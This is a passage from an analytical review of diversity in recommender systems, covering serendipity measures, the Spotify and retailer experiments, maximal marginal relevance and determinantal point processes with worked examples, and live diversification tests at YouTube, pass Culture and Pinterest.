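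SPADE may have a similar problem with accuracy. In the published results, it ranks the five algorithms in the same order as the accuracy measure on all five datasets. This may be because better algorithms also find more surprising items, though nobody asked the users whether anything surprised them. It could equally be because an algorithm gets credit only for items it predicts correctly. The held-back data consist of items people came across without the new recommendations, so an algorithm gets no credit for suggesting a book that a reader would have loved but never found on her own, which would be a clear case of serendipity.

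Hasan and Bunescu (2023), in *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, score a book's serendipity after a person has read and rated it. They multiply the rating, with three stars counted as zero, by the surprise, measured as how much the book changed a model's estimate of the reader's tastes. A surprising book that the reader hated gets a negative score, whereas the standard formula would leave it out of the count. An unexpected rating can also shift the model's estimate, so a dull book by a favourite author may count as surprising. The researchers labelled 449 books from four people's reading histories by hand. Their measure agreed with these labels much better than simpler distance measures did, though the labels record what the researchers found surprising in someone else's reading.

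### What people notice and like

A formula is useful to a recommender's builders only if people notice a difference when the score changes. In the BookCrossing survey, Ziegler and colleagues asked members whether their list covered a narrow or broad range of their reading interests. Answers for the item-based lists rose to about 3.2 on a five-point scale when dissimilarity had a weight of 30%, then hardly changed, although the lists' diversity scores kept rising up to a weight of 90%. The user-based lists needed a weight of 90% to reach the same level.

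The researchers suggested that people may stop noticing extra variety beyond a certain point, or that a list full of unappealing books may seem narrow because the reader can't find her interests in it, even if the books span many subjects. Either would explain why satisfaction with the item-based lists peaked at a weight of about 40%. Precision and recall dropped most steeply between 20% and 40%, so readers were most satisfied with lists that had already lost accuracy by those measures.

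Ziegler and colleagues also tested statistically whether readers' ratings of the individual books were enough to explain their satisfaction with a list. Satisfaction rose with both those ratings and the perceived range of the list, each with diminishing returns, and together they accounted for about 30% of the differences in satisfaction. The evidence is correlational, and people rated their satisfaction and the list's range in the same sitting, so someone who was pleased with a list may have described its range generously.

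Schedl and colleagues describe an interview study of automatically generated playlists in which listeners complained that consecutive songs were too alike but disagreed about what variety meant. Some wanted a mixture of genres and others a mixture of artists. Many wanted familiar songs alongside unknown ones. A single song that someone hated could spoil the whole playlist. This makes it risky to add variety with unfamiliar items, because an average over the list understates the harm done by one bad choice.

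### One person's variety and everyone's

Individual diversity, the variety one person experiences, can move in the opposite direction from aggregate diversity, the variety a whole population sees or consumes. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users and four pieces of content, A, B, C and D. At first each user consumes a different piece. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B, so each user's variety rises from one piece to two while the group's falls from four to two.

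Each user now consumes two items instead of one, so individual entropy over items rises from 0 to 0.69. Population entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.69, and catalogue coverage falls from 100% to 50%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all the consumption, rises from 0 to 0.5. Every user could truthfully report that the recommender had widened the range of what they consume, even though nobody consumes C or D any more.

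The distinction affects the argument from precedent. The all-Hesse list lacks individual diversity, while an assistant that gives many authors the same village names lacks aggregate diversity, though no single author is necessarily worse off. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. If the bookshop adds the same travel book to every Hesse reader's list, each list becomes more varied, but the readers still all see the same list.

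### The Spotify experiment

Spotify's experiment, which Holtz and colleagues analysed, compared personalised podcast recommendations with popular ones from 18 April to 2 May 2019. It included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. Each had a "Podcasts to Try" shelf of ten suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. The shelf disappeared once a person had streamed or followed any podcast.

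People with personalised suggestions streamed 28.90% more podcasts on average, with a margin of error of 3.81 points, from a very low base of about 0.08 streams per person. The growth came from newcomers, since 36% more people tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed an estimated 0.08 fewer each.

Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues, who measured diversity as entropy over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, caution that this comparison is not causal. Spotify assigned people to the two groups at random, but the comparison includes only those who became listeners. Personalisation drew in many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, so the two groups of listeners were different kinds of people. If the additional listeners tried only one show, average diversity would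 fall even if nobody's taste had narrowed.

Counting all users avoids this problem but creates another. Someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, so the average rises when more people start streaming. Across all users, personalisation raised average entropy by 21.16%. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing that personalisation increases or decreases diversity, depending on which users are counted.

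The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group. Their entropy fell by 0.070, about as much as the plain difference between the two sets of listeners. The method infers who these people are likely to be from their age, gender and account age, and assumes that nothing else relevant separates them from the newcomers. That is a strong assumption, because existing interest in podcasts is also relevant and is missing from those details. The narrowing is plausible, but randomisation does not establish it as it does the rise in streaming.

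The number of category tags on a podcast also affects the entropy measure, because the analysis divides each stream among the show's tags. Someone who plays only one episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who plays three different shows tagged only as comedy scores zero. Part of the measured fall in diversity could therefore come from the personalised shelf suggesting shows with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much.

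To measure diversity across the population, the researchers compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix in their group. By this measure, listeners differed from one another 5.96% more with personalisation (0.753 against 0.710). Some of this increase follows arithmetically from the narrowing of individuals' listening, because a person who listens only to true crime is further from the average than one who listens to a bit of everything. But listening was also less concentrated on particular shows. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, the Gini coefficient was 0.642 in the personalised group and 0.692 in the other.

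The recommendations also seemed to affect what people looked for in parts of the app that had the same design for both groups. Streams from those parts rose by 10.47%, and the entropy of listeners' streams there was 3.31% lower. These effects faded quickly after the test, and some vanished. Spotify had meanwhile removed the shelf, and in late May it gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position, so we can't tell from the follow-up what months of exposure would have done.

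### An online shop with the opposite pattern

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used simulations to show how a recommender could lead each person to new products while leading different people to the same ones. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment in August 2013. The experiment covered 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers, which sold goods from groceries to jewellery. For two weeks, about a tenth of the visitors saw products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed, another tenth saw products that people who bought the item had also bought, and the rest saw no recommendations.

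Both panels made views and purchases more concentrated across the shop as a whole, and the purchase-based panel had the stronger effect. Niche products sold more, but popular ones gained even more, so niche products lost market share. Individual shoppers did not clearly narrow their choices and, if anything, spread them slightly more widely. Lee and Hosanagar's analysis of which products people bought together suggested that shoppers explored new kinds of product, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

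The finding about individuals is weak, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and most of them bought one item. With so few purchases per person in two weeks, the diversity of what each person bought could hardly rise or fall. The finding about the shop as a whole, which is the one that conflicts with the Spotify result, is much stronger.

Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to measurement, since they looked at categories of content and Lee and Hosanagar looked at sales. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holtz and colleagues still found less concentration when they computed a Gini coefficient for individual podcasts. The difference between the algorithms is a better explanation. A panel based on joint purchases can recommend a product only once people have bought it, which favours products that already sell. Spotify's model linked podcasts to musical taste,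 which varies a good deal from person to person.

The comparison groups also differed, which may matter as much. Spotify's control group saw a list of popular podcasts, which pushes people with the same demographic profile towards the same ten shows. Almost any personalized list would spread their listening across more shows. The retailer's control group saw no panel and found products by searching and browsing. Compared with that, a panel of frequently bought items concentrates demand. Lee and Hosanagar considered a bestseller list as their baseline but rejected it because they knew of no retailer that showed one on product pages. Neither experiment included both comparisons, so it remains unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the algorithms and how much from the comparison groups.

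## Maximal marginal relevance and determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) and the determinantal point process (DPP) are two well-known methods for assembling a varied slate. MMR builds a list one item at a time and marks down candidates that resemble earlier picks. A DPP assigns a probability to every possible set of items. Both methods are based on the idea that the best individual items do not always make the best set.

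### When a varied set is better

Suppose the software has two slots to fill. The user wants either topic X, with probability 0.6, or topic Y, with probability 0.4. An item on the right topic satisfies the user half the time, independently of the other item, and an item on the wrong topic never does. Taken alone, an X item succeeds 30% of the time and a Y item 20%, so software that scores each item separately will fill both slots with X items.

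Two X items succeed with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45, and one of each succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. The second X item helps only if the user wants X and the first X item has failed, so it adds 15 percentage points where a Y item adds 20. Diversity helps here because the system doesn't know what the user wants, and it helps more in longer lists. Ten X items can never succeed more than 60% of the time, whereas five of each succeed 97% of the time. Gartrell, Paquet and Koenigstein (2016), in *Low-Rank Factorization of Determinantal Point Processes for Recommendation*, give the same reason for varying a set of products, that it raises the chance that at least one will interest the shopper.

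The argument for the mixed pair depends on three conditions. First, the software must be unsure what the user wants. If it knows the user wants X, two X items succeed 75% of the time and the mixed pair only 50%. Second, matching items must succeed fairly often. With these topic probabilities, the mixed pair wins only when they succeed more than one time in three. At a 20% success rate, two X items do slightly better (21.6% against 20%) because a second X item is rarely redundant. Third, one good item must be enough. That is true for someone choosing a film for the evening, but someone filling a playlist may want as many good songs as possible. At the original 50% success rate, two X items give 0.6 good items on average, against 0.5 for the mixed pair.

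### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) for search engines and automatic summaries in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. Their longer paper, *Summarization* (Goldstein and Carbonell, 1998), describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters. The top result is about the crash of TWA flight 800 near Long Island, and so are the next thirty or more. All of them are relevant to the topic, but each repeats the ones before it, and the reporter may give up before reaching a different crash.

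The ideal ranking would put next whichever document adds the most new and relevant information. Carbonell and Goldstein knew of no way to measure that directly, so they measured relevance and similarity separately and combined them in a weighted sum. At each step, MMR chooses the remaining item i with the highest value of:

λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between i and any item already chosen)

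The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the result is the ordinary relevance ranking, and lower values penalise repetition more heavily. Using the highest similarity rather than the average is important in long lists. If ten unrelated items have been chosen and the next candidate is a copy of one of them, its average similarity to the ten is only 0.1, but its highest similarity is 1.

Consider three items. A has relevance 0.90. B has relevance 0.85 and is nearly a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95. C has relevance 0.60 and a similarity to A of only 0.10. When the list is empty there is nothing to resemble, so A comes first. The second pick depends on λ:

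| λ | Score of B | Score of C | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.595 − 0.285 = 0.31 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.765 − 0.095 = 0.67 | 0.54 − 0.01 = 0.53 | B |

The choice switches at a λ of about 0.77. The method doesn't determine which side of that point is right, so engineers have to find λ by experiment or let users set it.

Goldstein and Carbonell showed the effect on a search of Reuters articles about Brazil's external debt. Two copies of the same article ranked eighth and ninth by relevance. At λ = 0.7, one copy rose to sixth and the other fell to nineteenth. An article about American officials' confidence in their debt strategy ranked last of the twenty by relevance, but rose to sixteenth at λ = 0.7 and ninth at λ = 0.3.

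They also asked five undergraduates to carry out nine search tasks with an ordinary ranking and with MMR at λ = 0.5, without telling them how either worked. Four of the five chose MMR for a final task. The fifth preferred the ordinary ranking because it grouped similar stories together, and another student planned to find a topic with MMR and then use the ordinary ranking to collect articles on it. The researchers recommend a similar strategy, starting with λ at about 0.3 and raising it to about 0.7 once the searcher knows what to look for. This fits the insurance argument, since variety is worth less as uncertainty falls. The researchers acknowledge that five students are too few to establish how common these preferences are.

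Selecting for variety need not reduce relevance much. When Carbonell and Goldstein used MMR to pick sentences for summaries of news articles, the share of relevant sentences did not differ significantly between λ values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. However, they compared only about twenty articles, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in relevance.

### The determinantal point process

MMR adjusts the scores of single items, while a DPP assigns a probability to each possible set of items. Odile Macchi introduced DPPs in 1975 to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share a quantum state. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) explains how the same mathematics can be used to choose varied search results or the sentences of a summary.

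The model needs a table of numbers called the kernel, with a row and a column for each item. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, build it from the relevance r of each item and the similarity S of each pair:

L(i, j) = r(i) × r(j) × S(i, j)

Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the diagonal of the table holds the squared relevances. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items. For two items the determinant is:

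r(i)² × r(j)² × (1 − S(i, j)²)

Geometrically, each item is an arrow whose length is its relevance, and the similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For two items, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram with the arrows as sides. For three or more, it is the squared volume of the corresponding solid. Long arrows that point in different directions enclose a large volume. If two arrows point the same way, the shape is flat and its volume is zero, however long they are.

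The arrows for A and B are 18 degrees apart, and those for A and C are 84 degrees apart. The table below also assumes a similarity of 0.10 between B and C.

| Pair | Squared relevances multiplied | 1 − S² | Determinant | Probability among pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.585 | 0.0975 | 0.057 | 9% |
| A and C | 0.292 | 0.99 | 0.289 | 48% |
| B and C | 0.260 | 0.99 | 0.257 | 43% |

A and B are the two most relevant items, but A and C together score five times as high.

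An ordinary DPP also gives probabilities to sets of every other size, including the empty set. A service with a fixed number of slots doesn't need these, so *k-DPPs* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2011) restricts the model to sets of exactly k items and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The last column of the table is a k-DPP with k = 2.

### Finding a good set quickly

A service that must choose 20 items from 735 candidates has more than 10³⁸ possible slates. Finding the one with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers therefore use a greedy method that builds the slate one item at a time, adding whichever item increases the determinant most.

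Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose a comedy-horror film has relevance 0.90 and a similarity of 0.7 to both a comedy and a horror film, each with relevance 0.85 and no similarity to the other. The greedy method takes the comedy-horror film first, and adding either of the others gives a determinant of 0.30. The comedy and the horror film together have a determinant of 0.52. MMR would make the same first choice as the greedy method because it starts with the most relevant item. *MAP Inference for Customized Determinantal Point Processes via Maximum Inner Product Search* (Han and Gillenwater, 2020) gives a guarantee for how far the greedy result can fall below the best one, but it holds only if every arrow is longer than 1, and none of the arrows in these examples is.

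The greedy method is also slow if it recomputes a determinant for every candidate at every step. Chen and colleagues avoid this by tracking one number per candidate, the squared length of the part of its arrow that is perpendicular to the arrows of all the items chosen so far. At the start this is the squared relevance, so A leads with 0.81 against 0.7225 for B and 0.36 for C. Once A is chosen, the software subtracts the part of every other arrow that lies along A's. B drops to 0.070 and C only to 0.356, so C comes next. The software makes one such subtraction per candidate after each pick, and the result is exactly the same as with full recomputation.

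In tests on artificial data, the new algorithm was about 100 times faster than an earlier exact method. An approximate competitor was about three times faster than that earlier method and lost 0.2% in accuracy. For lists of 20 films from the Netflix Prize data, the new algorithm took 0.73 milliseconds on average on a laptop, MMR took 0.23, and two other diversification methods took more than 100. *Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the algorithm to choose which devices take part in each round of training a shared model.

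Chen and colleagues also adapted the method to long feeds, where people see only a few items at a time and don't need the eightieth to differ from the third. This version compares each candidate only with the most recent picks, such as the last nine.

Even the fast version is too slow for a whole catalogue. Han and Gillenwater put its practical limit at around 5,000 candidates, so it can run only after earlier stages have narrowed the pool. If those stages retrieve 5,000 similar items, no later method can produce a varied slate from them. Han and Gillenwater propose an approximate search that could run earlier.

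The original DPP has no equivalent of MMR's λ. Chen and colleagues added one by scoring each set as:

θ × (sum of relevances) + (1 − θ) × log(determinant of the similarities)

They tested it on Netflix Prize ratings by hiding one film that each user had liked and measuring how near the top of a 20-film list it appeared. The hidden film ranked highest at a θ of about 0.7 and slightly lower at θ = 1, where only relevance counts. This fits the insurance argument, since lists that cover several possibilities do better on a test with a single hidden film. The result differs from that of the BookCrossing study, where precision fell as the lists became more varied. Whether diversity reduces accuracy may therefore depend on the data and on how researchers measure accuracy.

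### Where the kernel comes from

Most of the difficulty is in measuring similarity. The simplest approach is to set the kernel by hand from numbers the service already has. In a live test on a film service, Chen and colleagues took relevance scores from the existing ranking model and similarities from a separate model that learned daily which films the same people watched. A service could also measure similarity from descriptions of the items.

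Software can also learn the kernel from examples of good sets, such as past shopping baskets, by finding the numbers that make those sets most probable. *Expectation-Maximization for Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2014) notes that researchers believed this problem was NP-hard too but had not proved it. Most earlier work therefore learned only what makes an item good and left the similarities fixed. Gartrell and colleagues simplify the problem by describing each product with a short list of learned numbers, 30 in their test on Amazon baby registries, and computing the kernel from those lists.

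Kulesza and Taskar learned similarity from people's judgements in their 2011 study of image search. Each task showed paid workers five pictures already in a set of results and two candidates for the sixth place, and the workers chose the candidate less like the five. Five workers judged each task, and the researchers kept only the tasks on which at least four agreed, which was about half of them. Random choices would produce that much agreement 37.5% of the time, so people's ideas of what adds variety overlapped only modestly.

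The researchers then checked how often MMR and the k-DPP made the same choice as the workers, first with the best single similarity measure and then with a learned mixture of 55 measures. Random guessing would match the workers 50% of the time.

| Searches | MMR, one measure | k-DPP, one measure | MMR, mixture | k-DPP, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 56.0% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| Cities | 56.5% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
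| Dogs | 56.2% | 57.7% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

The k-DPP did significantly better than MMR for cars and dogs, and the two performed similarly for cities. For cars and cities, learning a better measure of similarity helped more than changing from MMR to a k-DPP. The most useful measure also varied, with colour important for cars and dogs and local visual patterns for cities, so no single measure would have suited all three.

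### Fixed choices and random ones

The greedy method always returns the same list for the same scores. Because a DPP is a probability distribution, software can also draw a set from it at random, and Kulesza and Taskar give an exact and fairly fast algorithm for this. Two people with identical scores can then receive different lists, and one person can see different lists on different days.

However, any single random draw may be poor. In the three-item example, a random draw omits A, the most relevant item, 43% of the time, and returns the near-copies A and B 9% of the time. Han and Gillenwater likewise found that random draws tended to have smaller determinants than lists built by approximate greedy selection. A service has reason to prefer the greedy list if its goal is the best slate for this visit, and random draws if its goal is variety between visits or between people.

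### How the two methods compare

MMR compares a candidate only with its nearest match in the list, whereas a DPP accounts for the whole set. Suppose the list holds a comedy and a horror film with nothing in common, and the next candidates are a comedy-horror film and a comic documentary of equal relevance. The comedy-horror film has a similarity of 0.71 to both films, while the documentary has a similarity of 0.71 to the comedy and none to the horror film. MMR penalises the two candidates equally. With a DPP, leaving relevance aside, adding the comedy-horror film makes the determinant zero because it is a blend of the two films already in the list, while adding the documentary makes it 0.5.

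However, a DPP can't represent attraction between items. Kulesza and Taskar point out that it never makes two items more likely to appear together than they would be independently. Gartrell and colleagues give the example of a basket with a laptop and a carrier bag, where a laptop cover would be a good addition. Their model can rank the cover higher by making a second laptop unlikely, but it can't represent that people who buy a laptop especially want a cover.

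The methods also treat near-copies differently. MMR's penalty for repetition is at most 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9 an exact duplicate of A would score 0.71 and take the second slot ahead of C. Under a DPP, an exact duplicate reduces the determinant to zero, however relevant the item is. For the same reason, the two methods' weights are not interchangeable. At 0.9, MMR chooses B second, but the formula of Chen and colleagues still chooses C, by 0.539 to 0.532.

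A DPP never shows two items with a similarity of 1 together, which is a weakness when the similarity is wrong. For example, two unrelated books with missing descriptions might receive the same default values and therefore a similarity of 1. MMR would only lower the score of one of them. Neither method helps if the measure misses a real similarity. If the software compares articles only by outlet, ten articles about one bank failure, each from a different outlet, can fill a slate under either method.

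A DPP has further requirements that MMR lacks:

- It can't usefully fill more slots than there are features describing the items. If a bookshop records only whether a book is by Hesse, historical or about travel, every set of four books has a determinant of zero, and the greedy method has no basis for a fourth choice. MMR would give all the remaining books the same penalty and pick the most relevant.
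- Similarities must not be negative. Some models give opposite items a similarity of −1, and since the formula squares the similarity, perfect opposites score zero, just as duplicates do. Chen and colleagues fix this by converting every similarity S to (1 + S)/2.
- The similarities must be consistent with one another. If A is 0.95 similar to B and B is 0.95 similar to C, no arrangement of arrows lets A and C be only 0.10 similar, and the determinant for the three comes out negative. People's own judgements of similarity may well be inconsistent in this way.

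MMR has a different weakness. It subtracts similarity from relevance, so its choices depend on the scale of the relevance scores. Doubling every relevance score in the example leaves the ranking by relevance unchanged, but at λ = 0.7 it makes MMR choose B second instead of C. The original DPP multiplies its terms, so doubling the scores doesn't change which set of a given size is best, though it can in the version with θ.

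In their live test, Chen and colleagues gave one randomly chosen 5% of users the eight most relevant films, another 5% eight films chosen by a DPP, and a third 5% eight films chosen by MMR. Over four weeks, MMR raised the number of titles watched by 0.84% and viewing time by 0.86% compared with the plain ranking. The DPP raised them by 1.33% and 1.52%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the gap between the two methods could be partly noise. It says that the team tuned the DPP's weight carefully but doesn't say whether MMR received the same care. In offline tests on lists of 20, a different method based on coverage beat both on the Netflix data and came last on a dataset of songs. (The next section takes up live tests of DPPs at YouTube and at pass Culture, a French cultural service for young people.)

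### A list of one

When there is only one slot, both methods return the most relevant item. MMR's penalty depends on the items already chosen, and there are none, so MMR ranks by relevance alone for any λ above zero. The greedy DPP picks the item with the largest determinant, which for a single item is its squared relevance.

Drawing at random from a one-item DPP does produce variety, but similarity plays no part in it. Each item's probability is its squared relevance divided by the total for all items:

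| Item | Relevance | Squared relevance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 43% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 38% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 19% |

These figures would be the same whether A and B were identical or had nothing in common. Adding another exact copy of A to the pool lowers C's share from 19% to 13%, because the calculation does not account for similarity between items. With two slots, the same model would not select two copies together.

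The insurance argument also doesn't apply with one slot, because there is no second item to cover the other possibility. The X item succeeds 30% of the time and the Y item 20%. Choosing randomly, with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y, succeeds 26% of the time, which is worse for the user than always choosing X. Any benefit from randomness has to come from elsewhere, such as what the service learns or differences between the answers that different people receive.

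Similarity matters again if the software takes into account something the person already has. Gartrell and colleagues recommend a single next product for a shopping basket, with probabilities that depend on what is already in it. If the basket contains A, the chance that the next item is B falls to about one in six, and the chance that it is C rises to five in six. A service could treat a person's recent items, or the earlier answers in a conversation, as the basket.

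That would help with individual diversity, but not when a hundred authors each ask an assistant for one village name, because each request starts with no earlier answers to compare against. To apply MMR or a DPP there, a developer would have to compare each answer with those other people receive, or train the model on objectives that score a whole set of answers, an approach that a later section examines.

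## Online experiments on diversity, clicks and retention

A diverse set of recommendations can score well on logged data and still drive users away, so a platform has to test it on real users and see whether they come back. Most live tests last two weeks or less, but the argument for applying lessons from recommender systems to AI assistants concerns value that people gain or lose over months.

### How platforms estimate long-run effects

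The basic tool is the randomised test, or A/B test, which assigns each user at random to the current version or a changed one. The change therefore explains any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, and that ordinary experiments are too short to measure them.

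A short test can mislead because people react to the change itself. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that confused users kept clicking because they expected the old website, and Microsoft stopped the test early. A gain that fades as people get used to a change is called a novelty effect, and one that grows as people adopt the change is called a primacy effect. A more varied feed could produce either, since curiosity about unfamiliar videos may wear off but a new interest may take weeks to form.

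Researchers can use three groups to isolate what users learn from a new version. One group gets the new version throughout, one never gets it, and the third switches to it partway through. After the switch, the first and third groups see the same version on the same days, so a difference between them reflects the first group's longer experience with it.

A holdout goes further by keeping some users on an older version for months. Spotify, for example, excluded a group of "long-term hold out" users from experiments on its home screen, including the podcast test described earlier. The drawbacks are that engineers must maintain the old version and some users miss improvements. If the company keeps changing the product, the holdout measures the combined effect of many changes.

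Most teams therefore rely on a surrogate, a short-run measure that predicts the long-run outcome. The simplest is an early reading of the outcome itself, such as the change in daily active users after one week when the goal is to predict the change after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that this surrogate is often hard to beat with more elaborate ones. A surrogate fitted to ordinary usage records can mislead because people with more free time click more today and are also more likely to still be using the service in six months. Clicks will therefore predict retention even if raising them retains nobody. A surrogate based on past long experiments avoids this problem, but few platforms have run enough of them.

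A correct measurement of retention can be misleading if the test ends too soon. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that gains new users at a steady rate and loses existing users more often when recommendations are poor. In his simulation, the old algorithm gives one group of users a quality of 0.75 and another 0.25. A new algorithm raises the second group's quality to 0.44 and lowers the first group's to 0.70. His formulas imply that a one-period test would show average quality rising from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users leaving falling from 14.1% to 13.6%.

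But the well-served group makes up three quarters of the users, and its slightly higher losses accumulate. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period and eventually falls 3.5% below it. Ma's model is not about diversity, but a diversity rule could shift quality in the same way, by helping people whose tastes the system knew poorly and mildly annoying those it already served well.

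### YouTube and pass Culture

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, used a DPP to re-rank videos on YouTube's homepage. They trained it on examples of users' preferences and tested it on live traffic. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and over more than four months of testing the effect became "even more pronounced over time". This is some of the best evidence for diversity, because YouTube assigned users at random, measured whether people came to watch rather than how much they clicked, and ran the test long enough to see a trend.

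A similar method did much worse in France. The pass Culture is a government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 a fixed credit to spend on cultural activities. Many use it for books and cinema and few for theatre, dance or museums, so one of the programme's aims is to broaden their habits. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, describe a ten-day test on the app's homepage. For each user, a model retrieved 1,000 suitable items. In two of the three groups, a DPP then picked 60 of them.

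| Group | Users | Click rate | Diversity score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no DPP | 137,188 | 0.54% | 3.132 |
| B: DPP with personal relevance scores | 132,063 | 0.34% | 3.512 |
| C: DPP treating all items as equally relevant | 131,458 | 0.29% | 3.590 |

The click rate fell by 37% in group B and 46% in group C, while the diversity score rose by 12.1% and 14.6%. An item gets 2.5 points if its category is new to the user, 2 if the type of venue is new, and less for a new subcategory, venue or genre. The score measures what the app showed, whether or not anyone clicked on it. For group B to have clicked on as many unfamiliar activities as group A, the share of its clicks going to such activities would have had to be about 59% higher than group A's. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report that share, so the test doesn't show that the varied lists broadened anyone's habits.

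Several design differences could explain why the two tests came out so differently, including how strongly pass Culture diversified. In an offline check on 10,000 users, the average match between a user and the recommended items was 0.525 without the DPP, 0.399 with a DPP that used personal relevance scores and 0.381 with one that didn't. Adding relevance scores therefore recovered only about an eighth of the lost match. This may be partly because the DPP had to choose 60 items, each described by only 64 numbers. It can't usefully fill more than 64 slots, so to fill 60 it has to spread its picks in almost every available direction, whatever the user likes.

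The two teams also measured similarity differently. YouTube's model learned it from users' preferences, while pass Culture used a general-purpose language model to compare titles and descriptions. Such a model might rate two volumes of manga with different plots as very different, and a novel and its stage adaptation as nearly identical. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that if a model's measure of diversity doesn't match what users see as diverse, the recommendations can easily seem worse.

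After the DPP selected the items, pass Culture sorted them by popularity. Popular items of the same kind could then cluster at the top of the page, leaving the variety further down, where fewer people look. The paper doesn't explain how the system cut group A's 1,000 candidates to 60. If it took the most popular ones, that may also have favoured group A, because the DPP groups would have lost well-known items as well as relevant ones.

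Pass Culture also drew its sets at random, so the page changed whenever a user refreshed it, whereas YouTube used the greedy method. Ibrahim and colleagues chose random draws because they expected these to help the system explore, and because the greedy method shows every new user the same first set. But a poor draw loses clicks immediately, while any benefit from more varied data would come only after the system had learned from it.

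Ten days is too short to measure such a benefit. Participants in the workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a ten-day test captures about 21% of the long-run effect, a two-week test 28% and a four-month test 94%. Pass Culture did not report return visits. The programme's goal also requires a different measure, such as whether people spent their credit on kinds of activity they had never tried.

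Still, we can't assume that a longer test would have reversed the result, because a 37% fall in clicks is very large and short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. The test is good evidence that this design put off users within ten days, but weak evidence about diversity in general. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight.

### How much variety, and for whom

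Later work at YouTube suggests that the amount of variety matters a great deal. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that varies the homepage by what a viewer might want at that moment rather than by how much the videos differ. The system estimates the chance that the viewer wants a channel they have never watched rather than a familiar one. It fills the first slot, assumes the viewer has rejected that video, lowers its estimate that they want that kind of video, and then fills the next slot. Viewers who seem to want something new therefore get more unfamiliar channels than those who seem to want a familiar one.

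In a randomised test on YouTube, daily active users rose by 0.05%, or 500,000 people per billion users. A measure of "overall user enjoyment", which combines viewing time, surveys and content quality, rose by 0.09%. Both gains were statistically significant. YouTube didn't disclose how long the test ran, only that it counts as long-term within the company. Homepage viewing and engagement with new channels rose further as the test went on.

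The researchers also varied the strength of diversification from 0.005 to 0.04 on their scale. As it increased, people watched videos on more topics and from more new channels, while the average relevance of the recommendations fell steadily. Daily active users rose until the strength reached about 0.02, then declined, so a moderate strength was best for retention. Pass Culture's strong diversification may have been well past the best level for its own users.

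### Removing variety from Pinterest

In a 2026 post, *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed*, He, He and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, reported the clearest case of a short-run gain from less variety turning into a loss. When they removed the part of the system that diversifies the feed, users saved more images on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than users with the ordinary feed. Their sessions also became shorter. In a separate test that removed only the determinantal point process (DPP), a measure of time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week.

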